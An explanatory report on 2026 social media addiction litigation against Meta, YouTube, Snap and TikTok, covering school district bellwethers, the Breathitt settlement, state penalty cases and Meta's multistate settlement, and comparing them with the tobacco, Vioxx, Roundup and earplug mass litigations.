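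### Which costs a district can recover

Breathitt's past losses were mostly staff time. The district also wanted the companies to fund a 15-year programme, costing more than $60 million, to counteract the effects on students' mental health and learning (Ortutay, 2026, *A school district's lawsuit against Meta for mental health costs was set*).

| Claim | Amount | Could it go to the jury? |
|---|---|---|
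| Phone holders, monitoring software and educational programmes | $62,330 | Yes |
| Property damage linked to a TikTok challenge | $2,183 | Yes |
| Time that teachers and other staff lost | $2.2 million to $3.0 million | Yes |
| 15-year programme | More than $60 million | Yes, as future damages |

The companies objected to the claim for teachers' lost time because Breathitt would have paid the same salaries anyway. Gonzalez Rogers found nothing in Kentucky law that requires a loss of earnings. When a teacher spends 20 minutes a day dealing with phones, the district pays for 20 minutes in which the teacher isn't teaching.

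The amount is harder to defend. Breathitt's expert asked teachers to recall how many minutes they had lost to social media on a typical day at various points going back to 2014. Few people could answer that accurately about last year, let alone a decade ago. The survey also didn't separate time lost to compulsive scrolling from time lost to content problems such as a cruel post. Gonzalez Rogers left jurors to decide how much weight to give the survey.

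The early dates also meant that Breathitt may have sued too late. Kentucky allows one year to sue for negligence and five for public nuisance, and Breathitt had been filtering social media on its networks since 2016. Its superintendent said he had spent about a fifth of his time on social media problems since 2017. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that knowing about problems with content isn't the same as knowing that a product's design is defective, and the companies had no evidence that Breathitt knew about the design.

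The companies did win one point, on public nuisance. Breathitt wanted the jury to award the cost of the 15-year programme as damages, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers to order the companies to pay for whatever the jury left out, a remedy called abatement. She refused, because federal courts don't grant such orders when ordinary damages would cover the same harm. A district that fails to persuade the jury therefore can't ask her for the same money.

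She did leave room for an injunction, a court order that could make the companies change their platforms or warn users.

Breathitt had an advantage over K.G.M. on failure to warn. K.G.M. needed her mother's testimony to show that a warning would have helped, but Kentucky law presumes that people would have followed a warning, so the companies would have had to prove otherwise. The companies pointed out that Breathitt still used social media to contact parents. Gonzalez Rogers thought this wasn't conclusive, since the district, if warned, might have adopted its phone rules years earlier.

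### The Breathitt settlement

Lawyers for both sides proposed test cases, and the court narrowed the pool to six districts. Breathitt was first, with a trial date of 15 June 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Bellwether trial set in federal social media addiction litigation* (2026). Calvert listed the other five as Tucson in Arizona, Charleston County in South Carolina, DeKalb County in Georgia, Harford County in Maryland, and Irvington in New Jersey.

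YouTube, Snap and TikTok settled in mid-May. Meta followed on 20 May according to the Daily Journal's *Meta reaches settlement before first federal social media addiction bellwether trial*, or on 21 May according to Ortutay.

The companies didn't announce the amounts, but the district, as a public body, had to release documents under Kentucky's open records law. According to Claims Journal's *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social Media Addiction Claims* (2026), the documents show that Meta paid $9 million, Snap and TikTok $8 million each, and YouTube slightly more than $2 million. YouTube also agreed to provide training programmes. None of the companies admitted wrongdoing, according to the Legal Examiner's *Kentucky School District Reaches $27 Million Social Media Settlement*.

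The total was more than the district's budget for the 2025 fiscal year, which K-12 Dive, a news site about schools, put at $22 million. It was less than half the cost of the 15-year programme, but about nine to twelve times the past losses that Breathitt claimed. Most of the money must therefore reflect the risk of a large award for the programme and what the companies would pay to avoid a trial.

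A jury might well have thought the programme too expensive. It would have cost $60 million over 15 years, which is $4 million a year, or about $2,500 per student annually. Spokane, a Washington district with 29,000 students that is also suing, spent $600,000, or about $21 per student, on expanding after-school activities in 2024–25. The two aren't equivalent, because clubs are cheaper than mental health care, but the companies' lawyers would surely have found similar comparisons.

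The K.G.M. verdict came two months before the Breathitt settlement and probably made the companies more nervous about facing a jury, but it doesn't seem to have determined how much each one paid. The K.G.M. jury assigned YouTube 30% of the responsibility, but YouTube paid only about 8% of the settlement total. Snap and TikTok, which no jury had found liable, each paid nearly as much as Meta.

### Why the payment doesn't scale

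The settlement works out to about $16,900 per student. If each of the 1,200 districts the plaintiffs' lawyers counted in May received $27 million, the total would be $32.4 billion. By July, K-12 Dive put the number at about 1,400, which would raise the total to $37.8 billion.

The Los Angeles school district is also suing (Sanganeria, 2026, *California school districts seek money, changes to social media apps in lawsuits*). The table shows the results of both methods for larger districts, using round enrolment figures.

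| District | Students | Payment at Breathitt's rate per student | Per student if the district gets $27 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathitt | 1,600 | $27 million | $16,875 |
| Tucson | 40,000 | $675 million | $675 |
| Los Angeles | 400,000 | $6.75 billion | $68 |
| New York City | 900,000 | $15.2 billion | $30 |

Neither method gives a sensible answer for Los Angeles or New York. A district with 250 times as many students needs many more counsellors, but not 250 times as many training courses. Each district would also have to prove its own losses with its own records and staff under its own state's law. Gonzalez Rogers applied Kentucky law to Breathitt's lost time and to the presumption about warnings, and California or New York law may be less favourable to the districts.

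Breathitt also had a trial date a few weeks away, which made its case worth more to settle than one still waiting for a date. And not all of the companies could afford to repeat the payment 1,200 times. At $8 million each, Snap would owe $9.6 billion, and its revenue is only about $6 billion a year.

YouTube's later deal is a better guide to what other districts might get. Claims Journal reported in November 2026, citing people familiar with the talks, that YouTube had agreed in principle to pay thousands of districts around $3 billion and to add safeguards for teenagers. The agreement isn't final and requires a majority of the districts to sign up.

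If 1,400 districts shared $3 billion, they would get an average of $2.1 million each, about what YouTube paid Breathitt. But most of the money would presumably go to much bigger districts. YouTube paid Breathitt roughly $1,250 per student, and at that rate Los Angeles alone would get $500 million. Unless the final sum is much larger, most districts will get far less per student than Breathitt did.

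The injury plaintiffs have no comparable deal, and thousands of their cases against YouTube are still active. Districts may be easier to settle with as a group because they claim similar kinds of costs and their claims don't require examining each student's medical history. YouTube also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with schools, since many teachers show its videos in class and Google's Chromebook is the most common student laptop.

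### What the districts gain from K.G.M.'s win

The districts can reuse many of the internal company documents from K.G.M.'s case, along with similar expert evidence. Her win showed that a jury can find negligence, and even malice, on such evidence, so the companies have to take the risk seriously in every school case.

The K.G.M. jury could consider infinite scroll, which a federal jury can't do when deciding a school district's design claim. Nobody knows whether the K.G.M. jurors would have found Instagram's design negligent based only on weak age checks and parental controls.

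The voting rules also differ. A federal civil jury must be unanimous unless both sides agree otherwise. K.G.M. won by 10-2 on liability and 9-3 on damages, and neither vote would have produced a verdict in federal court in Oakland. One juror who blames parents or phones could stop a district from winning, though that would normally lead to a retrial rather than a win for the companies.

K.G.M.'s award doesn't help predict how much a school district might win in damages either. At least one juror said they had considered her earnings and what she had been through, neither of which helps estimate the cost of a counsellor's time. Jurors may also feel less sympathy for a school district than for a young woman describing her childhood, especially if the district uses the same platforms to reach parents.

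In New Mexico's case against Meta, school staff gave evidence closer to what the districts need. Dinzeo and Swift (2026), in *Educators' accounts highlight evidentiary clash in US social media litigation*, described the staff's testimony about disruption in schools as an early look at what Breathitt hoped to present. The companies were trying to keep such evidence from the federal jurors.

### The Tucson trial

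The next trial is Tucson's. After Breathitt settled, the plaintiffs' spokesperson said it would begin in January 2027, but by July the date had moved to 8 February. In late November, Claims Journal still reported a February trial and named Meta, TikTok and Snap as the remaining defendants. K-12 Dive listed Charleston's trial for the same date, so the defendants might still face a trial if they settled only with Tucson.

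The two sides are still arguing over who can testify. In November, YouTube, Snap and Meta asked Gonzalez Rogers to exclude witnesses the plaintiffs had named late. TikTok was willing to accept them if the new chief executive of its US joint venture could also testify, according to Law360's *TikTok Backs School District In MDL Trial Witness Fight*.

Meta may also have a new argument about future costs. Its August settlement with the states includes daily time limits for teenagers and a block on school-day notifications, according to Arundel (2026), *3 things districts need to know about the $17B Meta social media settlement*. If those changes work, Tucson will find it harder to justify a programme lasting many years, though the changes would not reduce what it has already spent.

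Tucson's trial is due to start five weeks before the next one in Los Angeles, so the next jury verdict in either group of cases could come in a school district's case. Tucson has 40,000 students, which makes it closer in size to the big-city plaintiffs than Breathitt was. A verdict would give the other districts their first damages figure from a jury, but Arizona law will govern Tucson's claims, so that figure may not carry over to Los Angeles or New York.

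## What did the states' cases add, and how much do they owe to this verdict?

The state cases have cost Meta far more than K.G.M.'s. New Mexico won $942 million in court, and in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly all the other states up to about $18 billion and to restrict how teenagers use Instagram and Facebook. The K.G.M. verdict probably added some pressure on Meta to settle, but the states had sued years before the verdict, mostly under different laws, and were asking for much larger sums.

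### Why a state can win more than a teenager

K.G.M.'s compensation depended on what had happened to her. A state that sues under a consumer protection law can instead seek a penalty for each violation. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of two million teenage users as one violation, the maximum would be $5 billion, and the state would not have to prove how Instagram affected any one of them.

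To prove deception, a state generally has to show that Meta's statements about safety were likely to mislead people. To prove that the features were unfair, it needs evidence that they harm young people in general. Neither claim requires one child's medical records, so Meta can't defend itself by blaming a particular family, as it did in K.G.M.'s case. The deception claims also largely avoid Section 230 because they concern Meta's own statements.

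The ratios that limit punitive damages don't apply to these penalties, although the Constitution forbids excessive fines and a judge can award much less than the maximum. Most of the argument is about how to count violations. At California's rate, ten misleading statements would cost Meta at most $25,000 if each counts once, or up to $50 billion if each counts once for each of those two million teenagers.

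### The New Mexico case

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, accused Meta of creating a "breeding ground" for predators who target children, and of hiding what it knew about addiction and other harms, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. On 24 March 2026 a jury sided with the state. It found thousands of violations, each counted separately towards a $375 million penalty, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. New Mexico law allows up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, so a penalty of that size requires at least 75,000 violations.

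In early August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harm to young people. He also ordered changes to the platforms, including mandatory warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, for users under 18. The K.G.M. jury had no power to order changes like these. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict.

These sums are separate from the $25 billion that a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay over privacy and hate speech. The $375 million verdict is only partly about addiction, because the jurors also heard a lot about sexual exploitation. It is therefore better evidence that a jury will punish Meta for misleading parents than that one will blame infinite scroll.

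### The multistate trial

According to *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms* (Calvert, 2026), the group of states that sued Meta in federal court in 2023 claimed that the company had deceived the public about the risks, used features that induced compulsive use in minors, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial in June 2026. She found that the two sides genuinely disputed whether Meta had deceived anyone, whether its design was harmful and what it knew about users under 13, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). But she also ruled that, if the federal law on children's online privacy applied, Meta hadn't met its parental notice and consent requirements. The law covers services aimed at children under 13 and companies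 that know they are collecting data from children that young, so the states still had to prove that Meta fit one of those descriptions.

At a hearing in July, the judge rejected both the states' estimate that Meta might owe $1.4 trillion and Meta's estimate of $4 million. At California's maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, the states' figure would mean 560 million violations and Meta's would mean 1,600. The actual calculations had to cover several states' laws, but this shows roughly how much the total depends on how violations are counted. By the time of the trial, the states were seeking roughly $200 billion, according to Calvert.

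The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as the plaintiffs. The other 25 states in the suit were due to go to trial later. In the first week, jurors heard from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and from current and former employees who had designed the platforms or studied how teenagers used the tools for limiting their use. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) says the lawyers also expected to call Mark Zuckerberg.

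He never took the stand. The two sides announced a settlement on 26 August, in the second week of a planned six-week trial. Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same day after pressing the lawyers on its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

Meta was also on trial in Tennessee, which had taken part in the states' joint investigation but sued in its own court. The settlement ended that trial too. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, said the money would go to the state's Children's Digital Protection Fund.

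### How much Meta will pay

News reports give different totals, mainly because some include Texas and some include money Meta may never have to pay. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Texas negotiated its own settlement of more than $1 billion. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the two agreements' combined total at about $18 billion.

| Figure | What it covers |
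|---|---|
| $12.19 billion | What Meta must pay under the multistate settlement |
| $17.1 billion | The most it could pay under the multistate settlement |
| About $12.7 billion | What it must pay with Texas included |
| About $18 billion | The most it could pay with Texas included |

Some reports gave $16.8 billion, a number that appears in neither Meta's announcement nor California's.

The reported number of states varies for similar reasons. Twenty-nine states were in the joint federal suit. Another 18, including Tennessee, were not in that suit but joined the settlement, which makes 47. Texas is the 48th. The District of Columbia and three territories also signed, so Meta counts 52 attorneys general. California counts 51 in its announcement because it leaves out Texas.

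Meta will pay in annual instalments over ten years, according to Meta (2026). If the instalments are equal, the $12.7 billion comes to $1.27 billion a year, or about eight days of Meta's 2025 profit. Because money paid later is worth less than money paid now, ten such payments are worth about $9.8 billion today, discounted at 5% a year. This probably explains why Meta recorded a charge of $9.89 billion rather than $12.7 billion.

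The states would get all of the remaining $5.3 billion from Meta only if YouTube and TikTok each paid $5.3 billion of their own and adopted a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and better age checks. Half of Meta's extra money is tied to YouTube's payment and half to TikTok's.

This arrangement is good for Meta. Meta would pay more if the other two companies joined, but they would pay twice as much and lose some of the same teenagers' time. Calvert told Scientific American that both companies have "every incentive to join in" rather than face a lawsuit from the states. Calvert may be too confident, since $5.3 billion is a lot to pay before anyone has sued, and the states would have to win a comparable amount in court.

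### What Meta has to change

The changes apply to users under 18 in the states and territories that signed, and many concern features that K.G.M. blamed at her trial. This table draws on Meta's announcement and on the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

| K.G.M.'s complaint | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
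| Hours of use | Two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Use at night | A block from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts it |
| Infinite scroll | A prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use |
| Autoplay | An option to turn it off |
| Notifications | Muted from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours |
| Beauty filters | No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup |
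| Joining under 13 | Stronger checks to find and remove young children |

Meta must also hide like counts by default, offer a feed without personalised recommendations, and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Direct messages are exempt from the time limit, the night-time block and the school-hours rule. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies, and the courts can enforce the terms.

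Calvert lists several criticisms of the settlement. One is that the First Amendment would stop a legislature from imposing some of these changes. For example, the Ninth Circuit blocked California's attempt to make platforms hide like counts from minors, which Meta has now agreed to do. Other critics worry that users will lose privacy under stronger age checks, or call the deal "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that Meta has helped write rules its competitors will be pushed to follow.

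### Why Florida refused to join

Florida and New Mexico are the only states outside the settlement. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the money "peanuts" compared with the harm done to children, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm* (Eastman, 2026) quotes him calling it a "weak payoff attempt".

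*Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Torrez said the settlement left out protections New Mexico had already won at trial. The summaries from Meta and California don't mention chatbot restrictions or mandatory warnings, both of which the New Mexico judge ordered. But the settlement's limit of two hours a day is stricter than New Mexico's 90 hours a month.

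Torrez and Uthmeier have a point about the money. The table shows some of the awards divided by each state's approximate population. New Jersey's share comes from PPC Land and Massachusetts's from PBS.

| State | Amount from Meta | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | $942 million | About $450 |
| New Jersey | $525 million to $752 million | $55 to $79 |
| Massachusetts | At least $366 million | At least $51 |
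| California | $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion | $38 to $54 |
| Texas | More than $1 billion | More than $32 |

New Mexico won roughly ten times as much per resident as California will get. But it had to win a trial first, its case included claims of sexual exploitation, and it could lose some of the money if Meta gets the rulings overturned. At California's rate, Florida has given up about $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion. Florida may do better alone, as Uthmeier is betting, but a jury could also award nothing.

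### Did K.G.M.'s win bring Meta to the table?

The K.G.M. verdict could not have influenced the New Mexico verdict, which came a day earlier. Meta settled the multistate case five months after both verdicts. It had first tried to end the case without a trial, but lost in June. It appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which dismissed the appeal on 10 August, and the trial then began. If the K.G.M. verdict had been the main reason to settle, Meta would probably have done so in the spring, before spending so much on the trial.

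Meta also had much more to fear from the states than from K.G.M. Suppose it thought it had a 50% chance of losing in Oakland and expected to pay $20 billion if it did, a tenth of what the states wanted. Its expected loss would be $10 billion, about what the settlement costs in today's money. If K.G.M.'s win had raised Meta's estimate from 50% to 55%, the expected loss would have grown by $1 billion, but Meta would have had good reason to settle even without that increase.

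New Mexico's case was a better warning to Meta than K.G.M.'s, in which the jury decided only whether the platforms had harmed one person. The New Mexico case showed that a jury would count thousands of violations and that a judge might then order Meta to pay more and redesign its apps.

Still, K.G.M.'s trial showed Meta, as New Mexico's had not, that a California jury could blame the design or operation of Instagram rather than its content, and could find malice. Meta's lawyers must also have been reluctant to have Zuckerberg testify before another California jury, since his testimony had put off at least one of K.G.M.'s jurors. But he had already testified in Los Angeles, and sparing him another appearance can't have been worth close to $10 billion.

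Neither Meta's announcement nor California's mentions K.G.M. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, credits "years of pressure from advocates, families, and Attorneys General" in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). News reports often list the two March verdicts together as background to later settlements, as Fortune (2026) did when Meta settled with the Kentucky school district, but the order of events doesn't show that the verdicts led to the settlements. The overlap between K.G.M.'s complaints and the new rules doesn't show this either, because the states had been suing over Meta's design since 2023.

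### What the settlement does to private suits

The settlement doesn't release claims by individuals, schools or school districts, JURIST reports, and it gives private parties no new right to sue if Meta breaks its terms. California has earmarked much of its share for preventing or treating harm to young people, but none of the money compensates a particular child, so a teenager with K.G.M.'s injuries would still have to bring her own case.

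The states' agreement with Meta doesn't make other plaintiffs' cases much easier to prove. Meta admitted no wrongdoing and no jury reached a decision, so those plaintiffs can't argue that the states have already established anything against Meta. Under its terms, the agreement also sets no legal standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions.

Plaintiffs will want to tell jurors that Meta has now limited the features they are suing over. California's rules of evidence generally don't let them use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, and the federal rules are similar. The rationale is that companies would be slower to fix dangerous products if every repair could be used as an admission of fault. Both sets of rules also restrict the use of settlements to prove liability.

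There are exceptions. If Meta told a jury that it had no practical way to stop a 13-year-old scrolling at 2 a.m., her lawyers could probably cite the night-time block. Meta might also raise the changes itself to argue against punitive damages, as its lawyer did with earlier safety features in K.G.M.'s case. Meta would then find it hard to stop the other side from asking why the changes took so long.

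The trial may be more useful to private plaintiffs than the settlement. Mosseri and the other employees gave about a week of sworn testimony, which lawyers in later cases can compare with what those witnesses say next. At the approval hearing, Gonzalez Rogers raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential. Private plaintiffs want many of the same documents, so they would benefit if she made Meta release more of them.

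The settlement might also delay an answer on Section 230. Nevada and Massachusetts signed it, and Meta had asked the US Supreme Court to review decisions in their cases. Courts don't usually decide disputes that the parties have settled. If those requests lapse, the K.G.M. appeal becomes more important to the other pending suits.

### Whether fewer children will get hurt

The new rules' two-hour limit would have stopped K.G.M. from spending 16 hours on Instagram in a day, and their night-time block would have covered some of the hours when she was taking her phone back from the living room. But she joined at nine without her mother's knowledge, so the rules would have helped her only if Meta had worked out that she was a child. They wouldn't have affected her use of YouTube, which began when she was six.

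The default settings are likely to matter most. A teenager gets the time limit and the night-time block automatically, and a parent has to act to remove them. But someone has to change a setting to turn off autoplay or choose a feed without personalised recommendations. Few families may make those changes, since very few had switched on Instagram's parental controls, according to the evidence in the Kentucky case.

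A time limit may also target the wrong thing. Xiao and colleagues found that addictive use predicted suicidal behaviour, while total screen time at the start of their study didn't. A girl limited to two hours of Instagram a day could still feel unable to put it down, although she would probably sleep better.

Meta says that teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". Meta has an interest in saying so, because it wants YouTube and TikTok to accept the same limits, but it's probably right about at least some teenagers. If YouTube and TikTok agree, the limit falls to one hour per app and the night-time block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

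Calvert calls the arrangement "a 10-year experiment". Most of the terms last that long, but Meta has committed to the time limit and the night-time block for only five years unless its rivals sign up.

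## What did first verdicts predict in earlier mass litigation?

In four earlier mass litigations, the first plaintiff's win poorly predicted how the other cases would end. Appeals courts overturned two of the awards, the third award shrank by 93%, and the fourth case settled before the appeals court ruled. All four litigations still led to multibillion-dollar settlements, but the other injured people received either nothing or far less than the first jury had awarded.

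Plaintiffs in the tobacco suits blamed cigarettes for cancer. Vioxx was a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 after research linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Roundup is a weedkiller that Bayer acquired when it bought Monsanto in 2018. Plaintiffs say it causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer, which Bayer denies. 3M sold the earplugs to the US military, and veterans said a poor seal had left them with hearing loss or tinnitus.

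| | Tobacco | Vioxx | Roundup | 3M earplugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict | $400,000 (June 1988) | $253 million (August 2005) | $289.2 million (August 2018) | $7.1 million for three plaintiffs (April 2021) |
| What happened to it | Overturned in 1990 | Cut to about $26 million, then overturned in 2008 | Cut to $78.5 million, then $20.5 million | Settled during the appeal |
| Later trials | Few before 1998 | 16 verdicts | 27 by February 2026 | 15 |
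| Who won them | Mostly the companies | Merck 12, plaintiffs 4 | Bayer 14, plaintiffs 10, two mistrials | Plaintiffs 9, 3M 6 |
| Main settlement | $206 billion over 25 years (1998) | $4.85 billion (2007) | Up to $10.9 billion (2020) and up to $7.25 billion (2026) | $6.01 billion (2023) |
| Claimants | 46 states | About 47,000 | Nearly 100,000 in 2020, about 65,000 more in 2026, plus future patients | About 250,000 |
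| Average per claimant | Nothing for smokers | About $103,000 | At most $109,000 in the 2020 deal | About $24,000 |

The published Roundup results cover all but one of the later trials. In one of Bayer's 14 wins, the judge ended the trial before the jury could decide.

### What happened to the first awards

Rose Cipollone smoked for about 40 years and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her husband took the case to trial. According to the Tulane Law Review's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*, the jury found that the cigarette maker Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966 and that its failure to do so was a cause of her death. But the jurors also found her more than half to blame, which under New Jersey law barred damages on the warning claim. K.G.M.'s verdict form, by contrast, had no line for her own share of the blame.

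The jury awarded the $400,000 to Cipollone's husband because Liggett had broken a promise to consumers about its cigarettes. People considered it a landmark verdict at the time (Los Angeles Times, 1991). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit overturned it less than two years later in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1990). The Supreme Court allowed parts of the case to continue in 1992, but the family later dropped it, and Liggett never paid.

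Mark Lanier, K.G.M.'s lead trial lawyer, also won the first Vioxx verdict, for Carol Ernst, whose husband Robert died of a heart arrhythmia after taking the drug for eight months. A Texas limit on punitive damages cut her $253 million award to about $26 million. In May 2008 an appeals court found no evidence that a blood clot triggered by Vioxx had killed Robert, according to the Associated Press' *Awards in Vioxx cases are scrapped in Texas, N.J* (2008).

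Fortune's *Merck wins big in Vioxx lawsuits* (2008) reports that the Texas Fourteenth Court of Appeals didn't order a new trial, so Ernst lost outright. The court replaced its opinion a year later in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ernst* (2009) but reached the same result.

Ernst's case is the closest warning for K.G.M. The jury believed her experts, but the judges ruled that the experts' evidence was legally insufficient to prove what killed her husband. Meta and YouTube are likely to attack K.G.M.'s evidence in the same way, although the substantial factor test is easier for her to meet.

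Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, won the first Roundup case. The jury awarded him $289.2 million, including $250 million in punitive damages. Claims Journal's *Bayer Loses California Appeal of Roundup Verdict, But Damages Are Reduced* (2020) reports that the trial judge cut the total to $78.5 million by making the punitive damages equal to the compensation. The appeals court then lowered the compensation and kept the one-to-one ratio, leaving $20.5 million, according to Reuters' *Bayer loses California appeal of Roundup verdict* (2020).

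Courts usually reduce very large punitive awards, as they did in Johnson's case. Bayer's *Roundup™ Litigation* says that damages in the cases that had reached a final judgment by March 2025 had fallen by 90% overall. K.G.M.'s punitive damages are already no larger than her compensatory damages, so she is at greater risk of losing the whole award, as Ernst did, than of having it reduced.

### How many trials it took

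Merck at first promised to fight every Vioxx case. Juries sided with Merck 12 times and with plaintiffs five times, including in Ernst, according to The Pink Sheet's *Vioxx verdict tossed* (2008). Merck still agreed in November 2007 to pay $4.85 billion. By then it had spent more than $1 billion on lawyers, and tens of thousands of claims remained.

3M, by contrast, lost ten of its 16 earplug trials, including one in which two veterans won $110 million. It settled a little over two years after the first verdict, almost exactly as long as Merck took. A company can win most of its trials and still settle because it can't afford to try every case.

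The Roundup trials show how misleading the first few verdicts can be. Plaintiffs won the first three. In the third, in May 2019, a jury awarded a married couple $2 billion, which the judge later cut to $87 million. Bayer agreed to its first big settlement a year after that verdict. By Laplace's rule of succession, three wins in three trials would have put the plaintiff's chance of winning the next trial at 80%.

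Bayer then won nine trials in a row. After that, plaintiffs won five in a row in the last three months of 2023. Counting from 2021 to 2025, Bayer's *Managing the Roundup™ Litigation* lists eight plaintiffs' verdicts against 14 wins for the company, a success rate for plaintiffs of 36%. (Bayer has also claimed "favorable outcomes" in 17 of 25 trials, a figure that probably counts mistrials or dropped cases.)

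Bayer's trial results probably changed partly through luck and partly because the mix of cases changed. Bayer had settled with many plaintiffs by 2021 and says it settles other cases only when this helps its strategy, so the later trials weren't a fair sample of all the claims. The social media companies have also been choosing which cases to settle, so a run of Meta wins in 2027 would be similarly hard to interpret.

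Tobacco litigation took the longest. Smokers kept losing for years after the Cipollone verdict, and by 1998 none had collected damages for the effects of tobacco itself. In 2001, Grady Carter, a Florida smoker who had won $750,000 in 1996, became the first to collect. The cigarette companies had agreed to pay the states $206 billion before they had to pay any such award.

### What everybody else received

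The average Vioxx claimant's share of the settlement was about $103,000, or 0.04% of what Ernst's jury awarded. The average share of the 2020 Roundup deal was a similar fraction of Johnson's original verdict. The first three earplug plaintiffs won an average of about $2.4 million, roughly 100 times the later settlement average. These figures are before lawyers' fees.

Merck won most of the Vioxx trials and 3M lost most of the earplug trials, yet the average Vioxx claimant got four times as much as the average earplug claimant. The injuries explain this better than the verdicts do, because a heart attack claim is usually worth more than a tinnitus claim. The number of claimants also matters, because 3M's money was split among about five times as many people.

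If the roughly 6,000 social media cases in the two court groups settled at these averages, they would cost between $144 million and $654 million. Even the higher figure is about four days of Meta's 2025 profit, and all four companies would share it. But 6,000 is a small number for litigation of this kind. If the total grew to 100,000, the cost would be $2.4 billion to $10.9 billion. The injuries in K.G.M.'s group are also more varied than lymphoma or hearing loss, so an average would be of little use in predicting what one family would receive.

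Payments under the latest Roundup agreement vary widely, even for one disease. Lieb (2026) reports in *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* that average payments range from $10,000 for people diagnosed at 78 or older to $165,000 for some workers who fell ill before 60.

### Did a shared defence matter more than the verdicts?

Bayer's main defence in the Roundup cases was that federal law overrides state law on pesticide labels. The US Environmental Protection Agency had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, so Bayer argued that a state jury couldn't hold the company liable for leaving one out. The defence would apply to nearly every plaintiff, much as Section 230 would in the social media cases.

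The defence failed for years. The California court that heard Johnson's appeal rejected it in 2020, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and the US Supreme Court refused to hear two similar appeals in 2022. In 2024, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia accepted the defence, disagreeing with two others, and the Supreme Court then took a case from Missouri to settle the question.

That case did more to change the value of other Roundup claims than any of the billion-dollar verdicts, although its own verdict was one of the smallest. In 2023 the jury rejected two of John Durnell's three claims and awarded him $1.25 million, with no punitive damages. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7-2 that federal law barred his remaining claim (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). Experts had expected such a ruling to narrow Bayer's liability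 in tens of thousands of cases, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026).

The lawyer Goldfarb observes in *What Durnell Ruling Means For Mo. Roundup Settlement* that most claims in the pending Missouri class action had rested on failure to warn. After the Durnell ruling, plaintiffs could still sue over Roundup's design, or for negligence or fraud, but a Missouri jury rejected all three claims in the first verdict after the ruling, in October 2026.

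The defence came too late for Bayer, which had already spent about $10 billion settling most of the suits pending in 2020, according to DW. If Meta eventually wins on Section 230, it won't get back what it has paid in settlements before then.

Bayer reached the $7.25 billion deal in February 2026, a month after the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case and four months before it ruled. Bayer said in a statement carried by Business Wire that the deal would resolve claims that might survive even a favourable decision. Plaintiffs risked losing most of their claims if they waited for the ruling. A pending appeal can therefore encourage a settlement if both sides fear the result, but it discourages one if both expect to win.

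After the ruling, some patients' lawyers told the Missouri court that the deal was better than nothing, while others thought the payments were too small. Judge Timothy Boyer approved the deal on 20 November. Opponents can still appeal.

Court rulings were less decisive in tobacco litigation. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law on cigarette labels barred some failure-to-warn claims but not others, including fraud claims. Two years later Mississippi sued the industry to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and other states followed. Leaked documents showed how much the companies had known about nicotine. The defence that had helped them against Cipollone didn't protect them from the states' claims.

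A Section 230 ruling could have a similarly limited effect, ending claims over infinite scroll but not claims that Meta misled the public.

3M lost a defence common to all the earplug cases before any jury heard one. It had argued that it made the earplugs to the government's specifications, which can protect a military contractor from liability, but Judge Casey Rodgers rejected this in July 2020. 3M later put the subsidiary that made the earplugs into bankruptcy. Another judge dismissed the bankruptcy case in June 2023, and 3M settled within three months. The failed bankruptcy probably explains the timing of the settlement better than any one verdict.

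Merck also failed to persuade the federal judge in charge of the Vioxx cases that drug regulation blocked them. He ruled in July 2007, four months before the settlement. By then the time limit for suing had passed in most states, so Merck knew roughly how many claims it was settling.

### Is this social media's tobacco moment?

The comparison with tobacco is older than the K.G.M. trial. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had sued the cigarette industry as Connecticut's attorney general in the 1990s, said in 2021 that technology companies were facing their "Big Tobacco" moment. In 2024 Vivek Murthy, then US Surgeon General, called for warning labels on social media and cited evidence that tobacco labels had changed people's behaviour.

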